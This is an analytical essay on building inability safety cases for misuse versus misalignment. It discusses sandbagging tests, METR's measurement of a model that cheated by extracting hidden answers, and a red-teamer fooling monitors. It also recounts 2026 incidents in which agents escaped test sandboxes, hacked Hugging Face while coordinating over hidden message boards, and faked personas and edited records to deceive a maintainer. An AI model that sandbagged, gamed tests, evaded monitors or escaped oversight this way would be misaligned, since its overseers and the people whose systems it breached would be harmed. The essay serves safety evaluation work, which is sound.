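- **The demonstrations suit the model.** If a model is best at hard physics problems when it writes a simulation, demonstrations that only derive exact solutions will steer it away from its best method.

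The second assumption is harder to meet for misalignment than for misuse. A virologist can write a correct answer to a virology question, but it is much less clear who could demonstrate the best way for an AI agent to mislead its overseers for weeks, or how anyone would know that no better way existed.

The experimental results are fairly encouraging. In the AISI game, training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It also improved some harmless models, so the blue team still had trouble telling the two apart. But a developer making an inability argument only needs a score that doesn't understate what the model can do. If training raises the score, the developer can use the higher one, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

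In the same experiment, training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging did not restore their performance on the tests where they were. Training a model to do its best on one proxy task may therefore not stop it from sandbagging on another, so developers would need good demonstrations for every task in the safety case. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. They add that the tests they used had clear right answers, unlike many open-ended tasks.

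The type of training also matters. Jang and colleagues found that some models they had trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the hidden ability. This supports the preference for demonstrations in the standard inability argument.

Balesni and colleagues add a check that needs no demonstrations. The developer tests a series of models at regular steps of general capability and looks for a score that stops rising when it should continue. Suppose three successive models score 10%, 20% and 30% on a test of hacking, and the next, which is better at everything else, scores 29%. The developer should find out why before concluding that the new model is no better at hacking.

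This would also weaken the circularity, because the series can start with a model that nobody thinks could sandbag, and each later score can be checked against the earlier ones. But the check assumes that capabilities grow predictably and that the models differ only in size or computing power. Companies often change several things between releases, so a flat score might have a cause other than sandbagging. A model that knew the trend could also aim for the score the trend predicts.

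### When a model cheats

Models can also make a test hard to interpret by trying too hard to score well. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) used its suite of software tasks to try to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

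| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same set of attempts produces estimates that differ by a factor of at least 24. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

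Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable when the aim is to measure how much useful work a model can do. In an inability argument, however, it makes the same jump from "did not" to "cannot", because the model might have been able to complete the task as intended if the shortcut had not been there. The standard figure may therefore understate the model's ability, which is a dangerous error when a developer wants to show that the model is too weak to cause harm.

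The cheating also has different implications for misuse and misalignment. A criminal who wants working attack software gains nothing from a model that copies the answers to a test. But a misaligned model would need to notice and exploit a flaw in its surroundings to escape its restrictions, which is roughly what GPT-5.6 Sol did. So an attempt that is rightly marked as a failure at software engineering may still be evidence against an inability argument about misalignment.

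METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible judgement, but it shows that an outside tester may have to rely heavily on a developer's results when its own tests are unreliable. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

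METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. But the model also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

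### Why misuse arguments also depend on misalignment

A sandbagging model would also appear harmless in tests for misuse. Suppose a model could help a novice make a virus but deliberately fails every biology test, because a good score would bring stricter safeguards or more training. The developer concludes that the model would not help attackers and releases it without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system with very dangerous hacking abilities is rated "medium risk" because it underperformed on purpose.

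How much an attacker would gain depends on when the model holds back. If it gives everyone bad advice about viruses, attackers will get bad advice too, at least until one of them fine-tunes it. If it holds back only when it recognises a test, an attacker could get its full help immediately. The harm would count as misuse, since a human intended it and carried it out, but the developer would have allowed it by trusting a misaligned model's test results.

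A misuse inability argument therefore needs the premise that the model isn't sandbagging. The developer can support this premise in more ways than in a misalignment argument. It can, without circularity, cite evidence that the model can't scheme. It can also cite evidence that the model's goals are good, because a misuse argument doesn't have to assume they are bad. But the developer has to investigate the model's goals or its ability to scheme, even if it only set out to assess the threat from human attackers.

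Uplift trials still need this premise. A model might be less likely to recognise a long conversation with a novice as a test, because it looks more like ordinary use than a list of exam questions does. But if the model did recognise the test, it could give plausible but slightly wrong advice, which a novice would struggle to tell from ordinary mistakes like those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

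## Access, number of attempts and time

A test sets what a model can access, how many attempts it gets and how long it can run. In use, the same model may have much wider access, run thousands of times a day and stay in service for months. An inability argument also has to hold under those conditions, which differ between misuse and misalignment.

### What an outsider can reach and what an agent can reach

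Developers usually assess misuse just before public release, because that is when outsiders get access. Most outsiders can use the model only through a chat interface or a paid API, and the developer can filter their requests, ban their accounts or withdraw the model. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these limits. They can train away the refusals and run as many copies as they can afford, without the developer monitoring them. However, stealing the weights doesn't give them access to the developer's servers.

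A misaligned model could cause harm as soon as its developer starts using it, or even during training. By the time of release, staff may have worked with it for months, and it may hold credentials for the company's systems and write much of the company's code. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that AI systems write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check.

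People can't closely supervise work at that speed and volume, as METR's president, Chris Painter, said at the same hearing (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

As the reviewers of DeepMind's case argued, the setting a model works in can make up for abilities the model lacks. An agent whose job is to prepare a company's training data can corrupt it just by writing the wrong thing, while a criminal would first have to break in. The developer therefore has to list what an agent can access before deciding which abilities it would need to do harm.

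Some models never reach the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model most responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an assessment tied to public release would not have covered it.

### How repetition changes the odds

Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task in 0.1% of runs, where a run is one session of work from start to finish. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

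1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in each run. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 63%.

Now suppose that each failure has a 5% chance of ending all further attempts, because somebody notices and puts a stop to them. Over a long series of runs, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + s − ps)

where s is the chance that a failure ends the series. With s = 0.05, the result is about 2%. The model gets only about 20 attempts on average, so it hardly matters that 1,000 were planned.

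The table adds three other possibilities. All the figures are invented, and the chance of success starts at 0.1% in every row.

| What happens between runs | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Runs are independent and failures have no consequences | 63% |
| Runs happen one at a time, and each failure has a 5% chance of ending all further attempts | 2% |
| The same, but 100 runs happen at once and the company can react only when all 100 have finished | 10% |
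| Every run faces the same obstacle, so either all succeed or all fail | 0.1% |
| Each failure raises the next run's chance by a hundredth of its value (from 0.1% to 0.101%, and so on) | Nearly 100% |

Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable for an attacker who has the model's weights and is still working on a computer. They can ask for a thousand versions of an attack program, try each on their own machines and keep the one that works. Failures do them little harm, and nobody else sees them. The assumption is less reasonable once they act in the world, because a failed attack on a real target or a suspicious order of materials could get them arrested. An attacker with only a chat window might lose an account after a bad request, but can often open another.

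The assumption that failures can end the attempts usually fits a misaligned agent inside a company better. Every copy of the agent has the same weights, so if staff catch one copy, they can withdraw them all. But they have to notice the failure, recognise what it means and act. The 5% might arise because staff notice half of all failures and withdraw the model after a tenth of those. If they withdrew it after only one in a hundred of the failures they noticed, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding would rise from 2% to about 17%.

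An agent that understood this might also work honestly until someone gave it an account with far too many permissions, and only then make an attempt. If such an opportunity arises in one run in 10,000 and the company starts 5,000 runs a day, the agent will get one every two days on average. More runs therefore give the agent more good opportunities, even if it makes very few attempts.

Neither assumption works when runs can share what they learn. In the last row of the table, the chance of at least one success is about 85% after 300 runs, compared with 26% if the runs were independent. An attacker normally learns from failure, and copies of an agent can too if they can leave notes for one another.

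A test also tells a developer less when the deployed model will get many more attempts than the tested one. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would fail all 50 attempts at one of DeepMind's tests about 95% of the time, so failing every attempt is weak evidence about a deployment with thousands of runs. For manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a threshold of a success rate below 0.1%, but a model that met it could still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent runs.

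### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) attempts to assess conditions inside AI companies directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored these models. METR assessed the companies instead of individual releases and plans to repeat the assessment periodically. This approach suits misalignment better than a review at release, because the risk depends on all the AI systems a company is running and how well it monitors them.

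METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Only the evidence on means bears directly on an inability argument. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to its *Progress Report*, agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

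Robustness matters because a rogue deployment that survives discovery can keep making attempts, which would bring s in the formula close to zero. METR's conclusion therefore leaves a developer with a narrower inability claim, that agents could start something harmful but could not keep it going for long. That claim would be enough to rule out harms that take months, but not those that take an afternoon.

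Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misaligned model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The companies' most capable models can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so METR judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for these models. Agents were also noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an adversary's actions than at engineering.

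METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies could withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of their information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. None of this is a reason to think the central conclusion is wrong, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it.

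Outsiders generally find it harder to check inability arguments about misalignment than about misuse. Anyone with an account can test a released model for uplift, but only the company knows which credentials its agents hold and what its monitors miss. Anthropic's reports describe ways a model might sabotage the company, but outside reviewers often have to rely on the company's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

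METR's conclusion also covered only a short period, the four weeks ending on March 16, 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. AI development may have sped up since then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study, published in November, which found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If it is right, an inability result that would once have held for four months might now hold for two.

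In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July attack began during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI later found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

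OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

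These attempts were far from independent, because agents divided up the work and shared what they found. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though they hadn't run the experiments needed to measure this. If they are right, testing one agent at a time would have understated what the model could do once its copies could communicate.

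Early warnings didn't end the attempts either. An agent left the first message on May 12, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI removed their elevated access and rebuilt the affected system. This also wiped the message board, which the people in charge of the response didn't know existed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, notes that OpenAI then continued training the models. By July 8 the agents had a new board. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after a security alert on July 19, nearly ten weeks after the first message.

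The incident shows that these models were able to break into a well-resourced company without human direction. Better safeguards might well have stopped them. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. These findings are reasons to trust the safeguards, but they don't support a claim that the models are incapable of such an attack.

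The incident is much weaker evidence that the models could cause a catastrophe. The agents obtained credentials and limited private data, and OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected. The Center for AI Safety judged the damage limited in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, but warned that the same capabilities could enable worse attacks. The agents also weren't trying to do as much damage as possible, so the incident doesn't establish how much they could have done.

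It is also unclear how long the agents could have kept going against a company determined to stop them. OpenAI's response in early July addressed a security fault rather than the agents as a group. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the main model's weights. This outcome is consistent with METR's view that agents couldn't yet survive a serious effort to shut them down, but it is a weak test of that view because there is no sign that the agents were preparing to survive one.

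### The breaches that Anthropic found

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that in six runs its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

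These runs are poor evidence that the models could escape confinement, because Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, while telling the models that there was none. The models used basic techniques against weakly protected targets, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

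In Shah and colleagues' terms, much of this was a mistake rather than misalignment, because the models mostly believed that their targets were part of an exercise. That description fits less well for the four runs that affected one company. In all four, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

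The models' beliefs matter less for an inability argument, because a model that breaks into a company by mistake can still break into that company. The incidents show that access and a weak target can be enough for a breach, even without advanced hacking. They don't show that the models could defeat strong security or turn a breach into large-scale harm.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain none about 96% of the time. But this rate can't go into the formula as the models' chance of success, because the models weren't trying to breach outside companies in most of the other runs. Four of the six also came from the same test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

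The response was slow here too. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until July. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. During those months, there was almost no chance that an incident would stop further attempts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the best documented case of agents deceiving people outside a test. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

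In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so no agent had to break out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed within them.

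Going by the figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That is too often to dismiss as a chance result, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in other settings. These runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

An ordinary reviewer caught the agent's deception even though the agent had a clear incentive to be stealthy, which could give a developer some comfort. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 95% of such attempts and an agent makes 20 of them on separate projects. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 64% of the time. Whether a successful attempt leads to severe harm depends on who uses the project and how soon somebody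 finds the code.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. This is close to the case where a failure ends all further attempts, except that here the attempts ended only after someone noticed the behaviour. AISI concluded that harm can come from agents with privileged access inside research organisations, as well as from people who misuse public models.

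Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed more such cases on the same day as AISI. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, citing Axios, reports that companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. These range from agents setting up message boards to agents escaping their test environments. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's national healthcare database. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also meddled with the websites of three US government bodies, but said that none of those incidents was a breach.

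The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from, how many of the incidents succeeded and how many involved agents building on one another's work. OpenAI expects its review to take months.

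## Errors from carrying one argument over to the other

A developer that has tested a model for misuse already has many results on biology, hacking and persuasion, and reusing them for misalignment would save a lot of work. Shah and colleagues think developers can reuse large parts of the tests, provided they also consider whether the model can scheme and whether it might have sandbagged. Reusing the conclusions is riskier, because a model that gives attackers no uplift might still do harm alone, and one that could do no harm alone might still help attackers a great deal. Few people would state the inferences below so bluntly, but each is easy to make when the same tests are used for both arguments.

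### "The model gives no uplift, so it is harmless as an agent"

Suppose a developer recruits skilled hackers, gives half of them a model, and finds that both halves break into a test network 80% of the time. The uplift is zero, as it was for the expert groups in the earlier table. But the model may be as good as the hackers, and if so, it might also break in 80% of the time if the developer ran it as an agent.

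The inference fails because uplift is the difference between success rates with and without the model, and that difference can be small even when both rates are high. For a misaligned agent there is no baseline to subtract, so the developer needs to know how often the model succeeds alone, which this trial did not measure.

According to the benchmark *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models working as agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote and ran a protocol that had a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA in a real laboratory. The model might only save time for a biologist who already knew how to do this, but an agent with access to the robot wouldn't need the biologist. The demonstration covered a single procedure, so it doesn't show that a model could run a whole project.

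To repair the argument, the developer has to run the model as an agent, with the tools it would have in use, and report how often it succeeds rather than how much it adds to what a person could already do. Red-team exercises don't provide this evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that they end as soon as the model produces harmful content. Nobody then finds out whether a person could act on that content, let alone whether the model could. The paper also criticises these exercises because they rarely include a baseline for what people could do with ordinary web search. Uplift therefore goes unmeasured, though this wouldn't matter for misalignment.

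### "The model can't finish the task alone, so it can't help attackers"

Imagine a task with ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model completes each of the first nine 95% of the time, but it can never do the tenth because that step requires hands. Its chance of finishing the task alone is

0.95⁹ × 0 = 0

If a person can always do the tenth step, the chance for the two together is

0.95⁹ × 1 ≈ 63%

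A test that counts only completed tasks would give this model a zero, the same score as a model that can't do any of the steps. But someone who can do the tenth step and has a 50% chance at each of the other nine would finish the task about 0.2% of the time without the model and 63% of the time with it.

The person might also catch some of the model's mistakes. If they notice half of its failures on the first nine steps and have it retry each one once, again with a 95% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of success rises to about 79%.

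A developer who wants to show that the model can't help attackers therefore has to find a step that neither the model nor the attacker can do. If the two divide the work so that whichever is better does each step, their chance of success is

max(m₁, h₁) × max(m₂, h₂) × … × max(m₁₀, h₁₀)

where m is the model's chance at a step and h is the human's. A single zero among the m's is enough to stop the model when it works alone. To stop the pair, m and h both have to be low at the same step.

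This is a simplification, because it treats the steps as independent and assumes that the person knows whether they or the AI is better at each one. Still, some evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI, which AI agents carry out and update. It compares people and AI working together with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Relative to both, the combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

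*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that tests for dangerous misuse are tests of a human-AI team, and that focusing on the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". This argument is right when the person can do something the model can't, such as handle laboratory equipment. It is less reliable for work done entirely on a computer, where the model may be better at every step and the person may only hinder it.

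Evaluators could avoid the error by scoring each step separately. When the model fails a step, they give it a correct result and let it continue. They can then ask which of the failed steps the attackers in the threat model could do themselves, and check their answer in a trial with people.

### "The model is bad at hiding, so it is safe from misuse"

DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on the claim that the model lacked stealth, situational awareness or both. This doesn't show that the model is of little use to criminals. A misaligned model needs those abilities because it has overseers who would stop it if they knew what it was doing. When a criminal runs a copy of a model on their own computer, the criminal is the overseer and wants the harm to happen. The model can write out the whole plan in plain language because it doesn't have to deceive anyone.

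The criminal can hide the plot from other people without the model's help, for instance by inventing a plausible reason for an order. In terms of the ten-step task, concealment is another step the person can take over. The criminal can also make up for the model's poor situational awareness by telling it where it is running and what its goal is.

If the criminal uses the developer's own service, the developer may notice the conversations. The model's lack of stealth still doesn't protect against misuse, because the criminal, not the model, has to make the requests look innocent.

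Poor stealth does limit misuse when the model itself does something the victim can see. Suppose an agent can break into a company's network 60% of the time if nobody notices it, but it is so clumsy that the company notices and blocks it 90% of the time. It then succeeds in 6% of attempts. An expert who planned the quiet parts might reduce the chance of detection to 50%, which would raise the success rate to 30%. Someone who knew nothing about hacking might not be able to improve on 6%. (These figures are invented.)

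So the developer has to identify who must hide what from whom in each threat model. If the person misusing the model can do the hiding, testers should assume that this person will, or have a skilled person do it in the test. A model's failure to hide something supports a claim of inability only if the model would have to do the hiding itself.

### "The model is below the thresholds for weapons and hacking, so there is no misalignment risk"

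Misuse thresholds leave out sabotage, which a model can commit through the work its developer has given it.

Suppose a company uses a model to compile the results of a safety test on its successor. The successor completes a dangerous task in 23 of 100 attempts, and the company's limit is 20. The model records six of the successes as failures, so the successor passes with 17. To do this, the model only has to recognise that the limit matters and that nobody is likely to recheck the scores. It needs no knowledge of biology, and it doesn't have to break into anything, because writing the results file is its job.

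*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) analyses a similar threat from an AI agent that writes research papers inside a datacentre. The agent could cause harm through its papers, through malicious code, or by escaping, and the sketch concentrates on the papers. A model that was very bad at writing malicious code and couldn't escape might still write a paper that leads safety researchers to the wrong conclusion. However, the sketch assumes that effective sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, so a single misleading paper might not be enough.

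The damage may also come later. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which the current model weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a later model exploits the weakness. The earlier model wouldn't need the advanced hacking skills that the later one might need to cause severe harm. It might not even have bad goals, because the same weakness could develop if staff relied on it too heavily and let their own checks lapse.

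A developer might reply that abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is weak at biology and hacking is probably weak at sabotage too. This argument works well for a model that is weak at everything. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that conclusion doesn't require a separate sabotage test. The argument is much weaker if the developer has deliberately removed dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning that Clymer and colleagues list among the ways of controlling AI systems. A model that has unlearned virology could fail every biology test and still write the company's code as well as before.

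The fix is to add sabotage to the list of threat models and test for it with the access the model will have when deployed. Some of the existing hacking results may still be useful, for instance if the model would have to get around a permission system to reach the test scores, but they can't replace tests of what the model could do with the permissions it already has.

### "Other models already offer this"

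Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of this argument about misuse. Before releasing Beam, the company ran a small trial to see whether the model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Experts had identified 14 elements a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

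The trial only weakly supports that conclusion. It had few participants, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A comparison between two models can also show which one helps more without showing how much either helps beyond what people can already find on the internet.

Reflection offers the result only as evidence about misuse. It doesn't argue from Kimi K3's availability that Beam must be safe to run as an agent on a company's servers, which would be an error. A copy of Kimi K3 on somebody's laptop has no access to those servers, however capable it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more generally that a system evaluated under restricted access may pose different risks with more powerful tools, different users or a place in another institution.

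For misalignment, comparing a new model with an existing one is useful if the new model will replace the existing one in the same job with the same access. Suppose each has a 2% chance of causing serious sabotage in a year. Replacing the old model adds no risk, while running both raises the total to about 4% if the risks are independent. But a company that switches still has a 2% risk. The comparison might justify switching, but it can't show that either model is incapable of sabotage.

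### What a skilled team's failure does establish

One inference from misuse to misalignment is sound. If a skilled team can't do something using a model's full capabilities, the model should also be unable to do it alone with the same access. Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to hacking.

The reason is that the team always has the option of starting the model and leaving it alone. Anything the model can do by itself is therefore something the team can do too:

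success rate of the team's best strategy ≥ success rate of the model alone

This holds only if the team and the model have the same tools, credentials, time and number of attempts. If outsiders fail to break into a company with a model's help, we learn little about what an agent that already has an account there could do.

The model must also try as hard for the team as it would for itself, so the developer has to rule out sandbagging even when the team was excellent.

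The team also has to think of the strategies the model would use. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team has some advantages over an AI system, since it knows the safeguards, can try one strategy after another and can use AI for help. But they doubt that a red team could always match a system that produces superhuman plans. A scheming model might also withhold its best ideas from the team.

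Finally, the team has to know when to leave the work to the model, and people often don't. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone. The experiments varied too much for these averages to predict how a particular team of hackers would do, but they do suggest that a team can achieve much less than it could by letting the model work alone.

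The biology study by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since models alone often did better than novices who were using them. One long virology task even put the models at a disadvantage, because the novices received the published paper describing the method, while the models had to find the literature themselves and scored zero whenever they refused.

A developer should therefore also test the model alone and use the higher of the two scores. For example, a model might complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks alone, but only 25% with a team that keeps overruling its correct decisions. The team could have reached 40% by letting the model work alone, so the developer should use that score.

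Even if the developer has to test the model alone, testing the team is still useful. A model can fail alone for trivial reasons, such as a badly written prompt or a tool it doesn't know how to use, and a skilled person can fix these. If the team fails too, the developer has stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Why "no uplift" doesn't mean that the team failed

People can easily confuse a team that failed with a team that gained nothing from the model. The uplift is zero in every row of this table, which uses invented figures for a task that people do entirely on a computer.

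| People in the trial | Success without the model | Success with the model | What the model might achieve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who can already do the task | 80% | 80% | Up to 80%, if they used the model as well as possible |
| Novices who use the model badly | 2% | 2% | Perhaps 60% |
| Skilled people who can't do the task, using the model at full strength | 0% | 0% | Close to 0% |

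A developer could truthfully report "no uplift" in all three cases, but only the case where skilled people failed gives evidence about what the model could do alone. The developer therefore has to report the success rates themselves, how skilled the participants were, and how well they used the model.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models made no statistically significant difference to any single task in the main analysis, yet most of the people with models succeeded at growing cells. The lack of significant uplift is therefore not evidence that people working with models failed. Their success also doesn't show that a model could grow cells, since people did all the work by hand.

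Nearly everyone with models failed on the trial's main measure. But these participants were novices with four hours of training in using language models, and their belief in the models' usefulness fell between the second and eighth weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because the participants with models weren't a skilled team able to get the most out of the models, their failure is weak evidence about what the models could have done with the parts of the work that need only a computer.

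### Cases that belong to both

The examples so far have had one adversary, either a person or a model. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, finds that sorting disasters by who wanted the harm is less helpful for specific scenarios. Her example is an AI that gives a group what it wants by using up resources that belong to others or that future people will need. We can know who wanted the harm without knowing who supplied the abilities to carry it out, and an inability argument depends on those abilities.

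Suppose an attacker tells an agent to extort money from companies, then leaves it to choose the victims, break into their systems and negotiate. This is misuse, because the attacker wanted the harm. Yet the agent has to plan, recover from mistakes and avoid detection, much as a misaligned agent would. A trial in which people chat with the model would miss most of these abilities. The developer has to test the model as an agent, but compare the result with what the attacker could have done without the model.

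The attacker can still step in when an agent gets stuck, but only a limited number of times. Suppose they start 1,000 agents on the ten-step task and have time to do the tenth step for ten of them. They can expect about six successes, and the other 990 agents will achieve nothing. Once a model can do the tenth step itself, the attacker's time no longer limits the damage. So for misuse by autonomous agents, it matters whether a model needs occasional help or none.

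An agent might also go further than the attacker intended. For example, an agent told to lock a hospital's billing system might lock the patient records too, to put more pressure on the hospital to pay. Testers who measured only whether the agent could lock the billing system would underestimate the harm. Barrett and colleagues note that Google's framework has categories for misuse and for misalignment, but doesn't cover risks that combine them. Such a risk also arises when someone deliberately trains bad goals into a model.

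In other cases, the agent is in charge and the people work for it. A misaligned agent that can't do the tenth step could hire someone who can, perhaps without telling them what the work is for. If it has a 30% chance of finding a person who will do the step, its chance of finishing the task rises from zero to about 19%. A developer therefore can't rule out harm from misalignment just because the model can't do physical work. The developer has to show that the model couldn't recruit the help it needs, which means testing whether it can persuade people and checking whether it has access to money. In the incident that AISI reported, the agent tried something similar when it invented several people to press a software maintainer, though it failed.

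### Whether to keep the distinction

Richard Ngo thinks these mixed cases will become the norm. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on his research at OpenAI, he proposes, partly as a provocation, dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that people use today's AI systems as tools, but that as the systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, the process will look much the same as if the AI had decided to do it.

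Ngo adds that the two problems call for similar technical work. Companies have to monitor both users and AI systems, and much of the infrastructure is the same. Detecting a model that is secretly waiting to change its behaviour resembles detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. A message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, where the message usually comes from a person.

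Ngo also thinks the distinction hides differences that matter more for governance. Terrorists and states might both want biological weapons, but a policy that works against one could backfire against the other. For example, restricting openly available models might hinder terrorists, but states would have capable AI anyway, and the restriction could deprive defenders of it. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is also a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed widely. Ngo would instead speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. For most purposes, he says, we don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

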